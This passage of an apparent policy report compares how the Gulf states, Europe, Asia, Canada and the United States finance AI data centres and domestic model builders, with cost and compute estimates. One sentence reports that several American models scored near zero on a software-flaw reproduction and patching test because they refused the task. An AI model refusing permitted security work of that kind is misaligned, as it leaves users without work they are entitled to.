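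Humain's deal with xAI follows a similar pattern on a larger scale, although Humain has not published a clause making the investment depend on xAI renting the site. If each megawatt earns $1.5 million a year in rent after running costs, as assumed earlier, a full 500-megawatt site would bring in $750 million a year. The $3 billion investment equals four years of that income. SpaceX has at least shown that shares in a company that also rents out data centres can be worth holding. Its contract to supply Anthropic with computing brings in $1.25 billion a month, according to Morningstar.

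The UAE invests through MGX, which Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024. MGX holds shares in OpenAI and is a partner in the American Stargate project, as EnterpriseAM notes. It has also invested in xAI and Anthropic. MGX can profit whichever of these three competitors does best, and it has a reason to meet their managers. But because its stakes are minority ones, MGX could not use them to make a developer hand over its model weights.

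The UAE also agreed to invest in America in exchange for the campus. Axios reported that the UAE will match every dollar it invests in the Abu Dhabi project with a dollar for American AI infrastructure, which can include Stargate sites. If G42 paid only for the buildings of the first gigawatt, at about $11 million per megawatt, the UAE would owe a matching $11 billion. OpenAI could then benefit from both a site in Abu Dhabi and Emirati money for its American sites. It may want more money from the region. Lee writes that funds there were reportedly discussing taking part in a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

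### The Gulf's own models

Both countries also develop models themselves, and have released weights for at least some versions of each.

| Model | Developer | Starting point | Computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allam (also written ALLaM) | The Saudi data and AI authority, then Humain | Meta's Llama 2 for several early versions; others from scratch | About 4,000 GPUs, according to Amin |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | From scratch | Up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s on Amazon's cloud, for the largest version |
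| Jais | G42's subsidiary Inception, the university MBZUAI and Cerebras | From scratch for the first version and Jais 2; Llama 2 for some in between | Cerebras machines, at first in California |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5, then MBZUAI's own K2-V2 | Cerebras machines for inference |

Falcon came closest to the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it was among the strongest open-weight models. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so training took about

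6 × (1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

That is 4% of California's frontier-model threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The institute then turned to smaller models that are cheaper to run. The largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 series has 34 billion parameters.

In September 2025, MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. It is unrelated to the Chinese model Kimi K2. MBZUAI and G42 reported that it solved about 91% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 81% of those from 2025. It has only 32 billion parameters but appeared to match much larger models.

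Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed the comparison. They found that the model's training data included some of the test problems. They also objected that the developers had let K2 Think choose the best of several attempts, with help from another model, while its rivals had one attempt each. They concluded that K2 Think did no better on equal terms than other open models of similar size. OpenAI reported three months later that GPT-5.2 had solved every problem in the 2025 competition, so the test no longer separates the best models.

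In K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, MBZUAI replaced the Chinese base model with K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that training took roughly 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, only a third more than Falcon 180B had needed more than two years earlier. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as K2-V2. Parameters alone do not determine ability, but a gap that large is hard to close with better training methods.

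The champions' own choices are better evidence than old test scores. Humain offers Grok and its MiniMax-based platform, and Amin does not count on Allam to keep up with OpenAI. The UAE has invited OpenAI into its government services even though it funds three model families. The local models are still useful where Arabic dialect, confidentiality or cost matters more than general ability, and building them helps retain people who know how to train a model.

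### Whether hosting passes on skills

Gulf officials and their American partners say that the new campuses will develop local talent as well as provide computing. The Abu Dhabi campus is to include a science park for developing talent, according to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*. Sceptics think the host supplies land and power but learns little about what the foreign companies do there.

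The case for skill transfer is strongest in construction and operations. Khazna finished buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity for the newest Nvidia systems about 19 months after the project was announced, with more than 5,000 workers on site at one point. Few companies outside the United States and China have done this, and Khazna can use the experience elsewhere. But G42 already had relevant skills before it hosted OpenAI. Around the time of the Stargate deal, SemiAnalysis found that G42's cloud business was running GPUs in American and African data centres and planning sites in France and Italy. Microsoft's earlier partnership with G42 may have helped it develop those skills.

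The timing is similar for research. Falcon and Jais date from 2023, two years before Stargate UAE. MBZUAI now ranks among the world's top 20 universities for AI on CSRankings, which counts papers at leading conferences. It got there by training graduate students and hiring established researchers from abroad, including its president, Eric Xing, who came from Carnegie Mellon University. The UAE developed models locally by paying researchers and giving them chips, some of which were in California.

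Jais shows that a foreign partner can pass on skills. Cerebras engineers worked on the model and co-wrote its paper with researchers from Inception and MBZUAI. G42 was the customer and had paid for the supercomputer, so it could ask for joint work. OpenAI is in the opposite position at Stargate UAE, where it runs the cluster with Oracle. Its training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and it has no commercial reason to teach them to a landlord that also develops models.

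The Humain agreement offers more opportunity for learning, because xAI has promised to design and operate the data centres jointly. Yet neither xAI's nor OpenAI's announcement includes a target for local jobs or training. Companies can meet the condition set by Humain's venture fund with either a workforce in the kingdom or the use of Saudi data centres, so they need not hire anyone there. In the Aramco deal, the two Saudi shareholders agreed to supply Humain with talent, according to Abdel Azim, which suggests that Humain expects to recruit many of its staff in Saudi Arabia.

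SpaceX, for comparison, earns about $15 billion a year from renting computers to Anthropic, so renting out computers can be a very good business. But SpaceX knows how to train a frontier model because it bought xAI, and its contract with Anthropic does not give it the weights of the Claude models.

A Gulf government that wants more model-building skill would probably gain most by reserving some of the chips for its own researchers. In Abu Dhabi, 5% of the first 200 megawatts would power about 4,300 Blackwell Ultra chips at 2.3 kilowatts each. Each chip can do roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, the chips together could repeat the training of K2-V2 in two weeks and perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about nine months.

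## How Europe, Asia and Canada support their own champions

Humain and G42 build largely for foreign tenants and get their strongest models from foreign developers. Governments in Europe, Asia and Canada put more of their money into domestic companies that train models and into compute for domestic users. They also have easier access to American chips. France, Britain, South Korea, India, Japan and Canada all belong to BIS's group A:5, so companies headquartered there can normally import AI chips without a licence.

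Their programmes differ mainly in what the state does.

| Programme | What the state does | Who holds the chips | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (Mistral) | Lends, invests and buys | Mistral | Mistral and its customers, including Microsoft |
| South Korea | Runs a contest between model builders | Private cloud companies, with state funding | Contest teams, universities, companies |
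| India | Subsidises the hourly price | Private cloud companies | Approved start-ups, researchers and agencies |
| Britain | Buys shares in start-ups | Universities, with state funding | Researchers and some of the start-ups |
| European Union | Shares the cost of public machines | An EU body and the host countries | Researchers and companies in member states |
| Japan | Subsidises chip purchases and a chip factory | Private cloud companies | Their customers |
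| Canada | Helps a developer pay for compute | A private cloud company | The developer |

### France: a lender, shareholder and customer of Mistral

Mistral has trained its own models since 2023 and publishes the weights of many of them. The French state does not control the company, but Bpifrance, the public investment bank, owns shares in it and has lent it money. Caisse des Dépôts, another state financial institution, has agreed to buy compute from it. Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that the French armed forces are also customers.

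In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double its valuation a year earlier. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names Samsung Electronics as the lead investor. Nvidia, Luxembourg and the European Commission-backed Scaleup Europe Fund also took part. At that valuation, all the investors in the round together bought about 14% of the company. European governments have helped to finance a model builder for much less than it would cost to own one, but they have less say over Mistral than the Public Investment Fund has over Humain, of which it owns 51%.

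Mistral now also runs data centres. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from seven banks, including Bpifrance, to buy 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The loan comes to about $60,000 per chip. The chips are for a site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, built by the French company Eclairion (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). The purchase was to bring the site's computing capacity to 44 megawatts, though Mistral did not say how much of that the GB300s would use. At the 2.3 kilowatts per chip in Humain's Blackwell Ultra plan, they would need about 32 megawatts.

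The main product of this investment so far is Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Blackwell chips in its own European data centres and opened a public preview on 6 October 2026. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) followed on 29 October. Mistral has not said how long the training took. At 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip and 40% of top speed, three months would give

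3,800 × (2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

or about six times what the Emirati university MBZUAI used for K2-V2.

Mistral and the company Surge AI had professional annotators rate the coding of five models from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. Mistral Large 4 scored 3.74, ahead of China's Kimi K3 at 3.59 and behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 4.22. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 by then, so Mistral probably trailed the best closed models by more. Even so, a European company had come close to the leading Chinese open-weight models with fewer than 4,000 chips.

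The new model, Mistral Large 4, also did well in cybersecurity. It scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that involves reproducing a real software flaw and then patching it. Several American models scored near zero because they refuse the task, so the scores are a poor measure of which model is most skilled. They do show one benefit of holding the weights, which is that a government or company can set its own rules for what the model will do.

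Mistral's compute plans are much larger than what it has built. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026) reports targets of 200 megawatts by 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030. The 44 megawatts at Bruyères-le-Châtel are 22% of the first target and about 4% of the second. A 10-megawatt inference site at nearby Les Ulis was due to open in the third quarter of 2026, and Mistral plans to develop a site in Borlänge, Sweden, through 2027. The €4 billion ($4.66 billion) investment programme would pay for about 155 megawatts at the $30 billion per gigawatt reported for G42's campus.

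Mistral raises more money by selling computing capacity before it exists. Customers that buy its European Compute Units commit for about five years, with no early exit, and use the units once the data centres are running. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, calls this a forward sale. It works like Humain's search for an anchor customer, but with several medium-sized buyers instead of one very large one. Mistral's buyers bear the risk that it delivers late.

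The first five buyers are the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts. Stanciuc points out that ASML also led Mistral's 2025 funding round, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than an outsider's would be. The order from Caisse des Dépôts is also weaker evidence, because the French state has political reasons to buy.

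Mistral's biggest known customer is Microsoft, which agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European infrastructure, partly for its own AI development and cloud services. As in the Gulf, an American company will help pay for construction and use some of the capacity. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave Dastin no specifics, so it is unclear how much will be left for European users.

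Mistral's customers depend on these sites less than the plans suggest. Most run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). A French bank with a downloaded copy of a model could keep using it if Mistral failed or came under foreign control. Across the four levels of control, the territory, operator and model at Bruyères-le-Châtel are French, and the chips are American. No Gulf site with a model this capable is close to that level of domestic control.

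### South Korea: a contest between model builders

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five competing groups instead of one champion. They were led by the internet company Naver's cloud business, the start-up Upstage, SK Telecom, the games company NCSoft's AI subsidiary and LG AI Research. According to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025), the groups had to build their models from scratch and had offered to let other companies use them commercially. The ministry set aside about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and researchers, and planned to drop one team every six months until two were left (The Korea Times, 2025). That is about $27 million per team, compared with the $830 million Mistral borrowed for chips alone.

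The state pays for most of the chips, and three private cloud companies host them. One of them, Kakao, has 2,424 Nvidia B200 chips, including 2,040 in a single cluster for government use. The OECD puts the number reserved for government-led projects at more than 10,000. Universities, research institutes and companies apply through a common website, and the ministry and operators can move idle chips to another user. The OECD's *GPU provision measures under the National AI Project* (2026) describes a separate allocation of 264 B200s that small firms can use for free, with 64 for manufacturing projects and 200 for start-ups.

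The first round, in January 2026, removed two teams instead of one (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). The surprise was Naver, which runs the country's largest search engine. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), it failed the "sovereignty" requirement because of the weights in its encoder, the part of a model that turns images or sound into numbers the language model can process. Korean developers had traced those weights to Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry rejected a model over one borrowed component, whereas MBZUAI and G42 built all of their first K2 Think on a Qwen model.

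The ministry then held an extra call and admitted Motif Technologies, a start-up, as DigitalToday's *Motif Technologies joins Korea's indigenous AI foundation model project* reported. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) gives each team's score in the second round's independent tests on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Five days later the ministry eliminated Motif.

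This was possible because the index was worth only 25 of the 100 points. A state agency's Korean-language and safety tests were worth 15, ten outside experts gave up to 35, and users gave up to 25. The averages below come from 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*, and Motif's scores from Han (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Motif |
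|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 27.1 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 14.1 |
| Total | 100 | 68.9 | 65.8 |

Motif led LG by 16 points on the index, but its lead shrank to four when the index was scaled from 100 points to 25. It then scored 3.5 points below average with users. The users were 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public, whom the ministry selected at random within quotas for age and sex (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). In panels this small, a few enthusiastic or disappointed people can noticeably change a team's score.

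The ministry has a reasonable case for this mix, since developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and a national model that people dislike using will not reduce dependence on foreign ones. The experts could award up to 15 of their 35 points for a team's expected effect on the wider economy, which is likely to favour large companies with many partners. But the contest was meant to produce models that could compete with the world's best, and it eliminated the team that had come closest on the broadest international measure.

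LG, SK Telecom and Upstage have reached the final round of South Korea's national AI model competition and will get more Nvidia B200 chips. The ministry will choose two winners early in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*. SK Telecom's latest model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor. LG's research co-head defends his team's modest progress by saying it first had to learn to train a much larger model, as 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. Upstage plans to put its model into Daum, a Korean web portal.

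Money Today (2026) reported that the South Korean government may stop spreading chips among several teams and concentrate on one large model. If three teams split a fixed number of chips equally, each needs three times as long for the same training run as a single team using all of them. A contest protects the state against backing the wrong company, and several Korean companies now know how to train a large model, but none of them gets enough chips to train one quickly.

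### India: cheaper hours on private chips

India's government subsidises compute on chips owned by private cloud companies such as Yotta and E2E Networks. Singh and Sengupta put the budget of its IndiaAI Mission at 10,000 crore rupees, or about $1.14 billion, with a little under half for compute. The companies bid to join the scheme, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets the rate the others must match. Start-ups, universities and public agencies then apply for computing time, and the government pays up to 40% of their bill.

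By the end of 2025 the scheme covered about 38,000 chips at a subsidised average of 65 rupees (about $0.74) an hour. If the government pays the full 40%, the provider receives

65 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 108 rupees,

or about $1.24, and the state adds 43 rupees to what the user pays. The compute budget of roughly 45 billion rupees could then support all 38,000 chips, running constantly, for about three years. Buying the same chips at $30,000 each would have cost $1.1 billion, the whole budget of the mission. The scheme is cheap because the government pays only for hours that someone uses, which leaves the provider with the cost of idle chips. Providers will therefore hesitate to buy the newest and most expensive processors unless they expect other customers too.

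Most of the chips come from Nvidia, with some from AMD, Intel and Amazon, all of them American.

The government has selected 12 groups to build Indian models. Sarvam, in Bangalore, got the largest early allocation, 4,096 H100s for six months, with a subsidy of about 990 million rupees ($11 million). Its first prominent model after being selected, Sarvam-M, was a fine-tuned version of one of Mistral's open-weight models. In February 2026 it presented two models it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The scheme has therefore produced the home-built model for Indian languages that it promised, though one far smaller than Kimi K3 or Mistral Large 4.

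Singh and Sengupta worry that changes made after training, such as retraining a model on user feedback or connecting it to other services, can bring back a foreign dependency or alter how the model behaves. They find no coordinated system in India for checking updates, correcting bias and monitoring models in use. They argue that India therefore risks paying for sovereign inputs without getting sovereign outcomes. They wrote this in November 2025, before Sarvam's larger models appeared, but new models make the gap more pressing because government services may soon rely on them.

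### Britain: shares in start-ups

Britain's government set up the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026. The fund buys shares in British AI companies, typically investing £1 million to £10 million in each. It can also offer up to a million GPU-hours on the country's public supercomputers, help with visas and a route to government contracts. Chancellor John Healey's first budget added £140 million, partly for robotics.

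By July the fund had backed four companies. Callosum works on computers that combine different kinds of chips, and Cusp AI searches for new materials. Ineffable Intelligence, led by the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, wants to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human writing. Isomorphic Labs designs drugs and began as part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. None of them sells a general-purpose chatbot or plans to host foreign developers. The fund is betting that Britain can lead in specialised fields or in a different approach to AI.

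A million GPU-hours is enough to run 3,800 chips, the number used to train Mistral Large 4, for 11 days. That is plenty to train a materials model but too little to train a frontier model. The supercomputers are also small by industry standards. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and academic researchers use them too.

Small shareholdings give a government little control. Cusp AI was reportedly valued at £2 billion in July, so £10 million would buy 0.5% of it. A stake that size would not have stopped Google from buying DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. Britain can block a foreign takeover under its National Security and Investment Act of 2021 whether or not it owns shares. Shares do let taxpayers profit if a company succeeds, unlike a grant.

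British venture capitalists say the fund is tiny compared with private investment in AI, and that expensive electricity and slow grid connections matter more. The fund is far too small to build a frontier developer, but it can make a difference as an early investor, since £10 million is a lot of money to a company with a dozen employees.

### The European Union: public machines shared between countries

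EU members pool money for supercomputers that few of them would buy alone. EuroHPC, an EU body, buys the machines together with the host countries. Since 2024 it has chosen 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres with staff who help companies and researchers use them for AI. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time for research, including on a machine in another member state. The largest machine, Jupiter, opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. It also runs climate models and other scientific work, so AI developers get only part of its capacity.

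Sharing supercomputers helps small countries most. A Slovenian start-up can train on a machine in Germany or Finland without Slovenia having to find enough work to keep the machine in use for the rest of the year. But time on public supercomputers is allocated in fixed amounts after a review of each proposal, which suits research projects better than commercial services that have to respond to users at any hour.

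The Commission wants to add "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, enough to train very large models. At 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts per chip, each gigafactory would need 230 to 330 megawatts. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, with private companies paying much of the cost. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites. These don't commit anyone to build, so they are better evidence that companies want public co-financing than that Europe will have the capacity.

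On 3 June 2026 the European Commission published its European Technological Sovereignty Package, which targets €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. The Commission has not settled who will pay, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. One of the package's two main proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, which requires growth of 17% to 25% a year.

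Spread evenly, the target comes to $49 billion a year in public and private money, or 7% of the $700 billion that Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026.

Nine days after the package came out, the US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models and European politicians demanded faster progress. Cristina Caffarra, who leads EuroStack, an industry group that campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened its buy-European measures under pressure from Washington. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard, and member states would enforce it. If the rest go to American clouds, European providers will lack the steady customers that lenders want. But a stricter rule would force hospitals and ministries to buy from European companies that may be more expensive or less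 reliable.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubts that Europe should join the AI race. She told Nolan that it should develop smaller, efficient models that need less electricity, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would be worth the cost. Her advice suits uses such as translation and public services, but is less convincing for cyber defence, where the attacker may have the better model. Mistral's results also suggest that the choice between efficient and competitive models is less stark than it seems, because Mistral came near the best open-weight models with a cluster much smaller than one gigafactory.

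### Japan and Canada

Since 2024 Japan's economy ministry has paid up to half the cost of AI computing equipment for domestic cloud companies such as Sakura Internet and SoftBank, which own the machines and sell time on them. A separate programme, GENIAC, helps several selected model developers pay for training.

Japan is also trying to make advanced chips at home. It has promised more than 1.7 trillion yen (over $11 billion) to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that aims to start mass production of some of the most advanced chips in 2027. That is about ten times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Rapidus made its first prototype transistors for these chips in 2025, but much more experienced manufacturers have failed to get from prototypes to millions of reliable chips. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will have a factory for AI processors, but it will still need chip designs and equipment that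 falls under American and Dutch export controls.

Canada subsidises a developer's purchases of compute. In December 2024 it launched a C$2 billion compute strategy and promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own models, to help it buy compute in Canada. Cohere chose CoreWeave, an American cloud company that was to run a new data centre in Ontario with American chips. The subsidy got Cohere compute in Canada quickly, but it also brought business to an operator subject to US jurisdiction.

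This arrangement fits poorly with Prime Minister Carney's warning about dependence on "hegemons and hyper-scalers". In June 2026 Canada turned to a wider range of suppliers and partner countries. That month Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

### Fewer chips, more training at home

Most of these countries have nothing on the scale of the Gulf's planned campuses. The largest blocks of chips whose size is known or can be estimated from their power compare as follows.

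| Block of chips | Approximate number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 87,000, at 2.3 kW each | Buildings finished |
| Humain's October 2026 expansion | 27,000 | Announced |
| Jupiter, Germany | 24,000 | Operating |
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | 13,800 | Financed, site operating |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | Operating |
| Sarvam's allocation, India | 4,096 | Used for training |
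| Kakao's government cluster, South Korea | 2,040 | State-funded |

Jupiter looks large, but its chips are of the H100 generation, so the whole machine has the speed of roughly 9,500 Blackwell Ultra chips.

Domestic developers control what runs on much of this smaller capacity, at least during a training run. South Korea's ministry set aside less than a twentieth of what Humain paid for its xAI shares, and the Korean money helped produce several large models whose weights stay in South Korea.

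The Gulf approach is better at getting large amounts of power and chips into one place. A government that puts domestic start-ups first has to keep paying subsidies or accept a small site. France's champion, Mistral, faces this limit as it tries to grow from 44 megawatts to a gigawatt. It has turned to Microsoft for part of the money, and under an August 2026 agreement worth hundreds of millions of euros it will explore renting American chips in data centres owned by Humain, the Saudi champion.

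## How the United States builds AI capacity

Private companies pay for most data centres in the United States, choose where to build them and train the models that run in them. The country has no national AI champion like those in the Gulf. Governments help with land, permits and some loans. Since June 2026, federal officials have also influenced when the strongest models come out and who gets them first.

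### Who pays

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supply much of the money for building AI capacity in the United States. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tallies their planned capital spending, which covers buildings, chips and other equipment that lasts for years.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
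| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, though some of that has little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. The total comes to about $2.3 billion a day, so they spend in little more than a day what Aramco is putting into Humain in cash in all of 2026.

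They can do this because they already earn large profits from cloud services, advertising, software and retail. Humain has no older business to draw on.

Large American technology companies borrow too, sometimes through separate companies. In October 2025 Meta set up a $27 billion joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build a campus in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns the rest and leases the buildings from it. Meta can leave after four years, but if it does, it has promised to cover part of any fall in the site's value. Lenders to the venture therefore rely on Meta's credit, whereas Humain has to find an outside tenant whose credit is good enough for lenders.

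### Stargate and OpenAI's bills

OpenAI does not have profits on that scale and rents most of its computing power. It announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025 with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, and the partners spoke of investing $500 billion over four years. President Trump hosted the event, but the federal government put in no money.

At the first campus, near Abilene in Texas, the data centre developer Crusoe put up the buildings. Oracle leases them, installs Nvidia chips and sells the computing capacity to OpenAI. The campus was nearly complete in November 2026, and Vera Rubin systems were on their way, according to *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026).

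Scott (2026) reports in *Oracle (NYSE* that OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $100 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) by July 2026. The Oracle contract's average annual cost is 60% of that combined revenue, and OpenAI earns only part of the revenue and has other suppliers to pay. OpenAI can afford the contract only if its sales keep growing quickly or investors cover the difference.

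Oracle has to buy chips long before it collects most of the rent. In November it raised $20 billion, about half from new shares and half from debt. It also arranged vendor financing, in which suppliers lend a customer money or let it pay later. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reported Oracle's announcement that it now had everything it needed to perform the contract. Oracle can therefore build the capacity, but its shareholders and lenders bear the risk that OpenAI will be unable to pay for it until the contract ends.

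OpenAI has since made larger plans, leasing a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). At the $30 billion per gigawatt reported for G42's first phase, a campus that size would cost about $300 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) describes how Nvidia could help finance such a project by promising to repay the lenders if the borrower could not. Much of the loan would presumably be spent on Nvidia's chips, so a slump in AI demand would hurt Nvidia through both lost sales and the guarantee.

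### The fall in AI shares

Investors became nervous in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, fell 5.5% on 5 November and closed about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Reuters attributed the November drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and a possible slowdown in construction after the Democrats' midterm victory (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026).

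A falling share price makes construction more expensive for a company that sells shares to pay for it. If the price drops by a quarter, the company must issue a third more shares to raise the same amount, and its existing owners own a smaller part of the business. Oracle still sold about $10 billion of stock that month.

The largest spenders had hardly changed their plans by the end of October. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found strong demand for AI in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. All of this came before the worst day in November, so the next spending forecasts will be a better test of their plans. If money becomes scarce, Oracle and OpenAI will be affected before the hyperscalers, which can keep building for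 some time out of their own profits. Humain is less exposed to share prices, but it depends on a state fund that has already told its companies to ask for less.

### Chips, models and customers

An American company needs no export licence to install American chips at home, and it has more suppliers to choose from. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Humain buys from Nvidia and AMD, but it needs the US government's permission for either.

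Almost all of these chips come from TSMC, mostly from its factories in Taiwan. TSMC is building factories in Arizona with the help of up to $6.6 billion in US grants. In October 2025, it began production there of Blackwell wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips. Its most advanced production is still in Taiwan, so a blockade of the island would cut the supply of new chips to data centers in Texas as well as those in Riyadh.

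American developers also take Gulf money, including from MGX. Losing it would make fundraising harder, but they can also raise money from American companies, pension funds and the stock market.

The leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep control of the weights of their best models and decide where to run them. Most of their customers are private businesses and individuals, and the home market is large enough to fill many data centres without exports. But some of the demand comes from within the industry. OpenAI is Oracle's biggest AI customer, and Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX. If a developer can no longer raise money, the company supplying its computing loses a customer.

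### What governments contribute

In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, generally those that need more than 100 megawatts. That month the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, as places where companies could build data centres and power plants.

Local governments can still hold up a project. SpaceX's $74 billion plan includes a 6-gigawatt site in Cochise County, Arizona, and a gas-powered site at Starbase, Texas. The Arizona site needs a county permit and the Texas site depends on a tax vote, with both decisions due on 9 December 2026, according to *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026). Humain is planning a campus the same size as the Arizona one, but its chairman is the Saudi crown prince, so local officials are unlikely to block it.

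Washington also lends money for power supply. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to Constellation, an electricity company, to restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the output for 20 years. The loan makes the project cheaper, but Constellation had announced the restart a year earlier because of Microsoft's contract.

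Public research programmes are small compared with private spending, though large by other countries' standards. The National Science Foundation runs a pilot scheme that gives academics computing time from federal agencies and companies. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The European Union hopes to put about that many chips in each of its gigafactories.

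The United States has come closest to backing a national champion with Intel, the main American rival to TSMC in advanced chipmaking. In August 2025 the government bought nearly 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using grant money it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. The government took no board seat, so its position is more like the French state's in Mistral than the Public Investment Fund's in Humain.

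The government matters much less as a customer. The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and awarded contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each is worth at most 0.2% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue a year later. Officials who want to influence these companies therefore need stronger leverage than the threat of cancelling contracts.

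### The "voluntary framework" for new models

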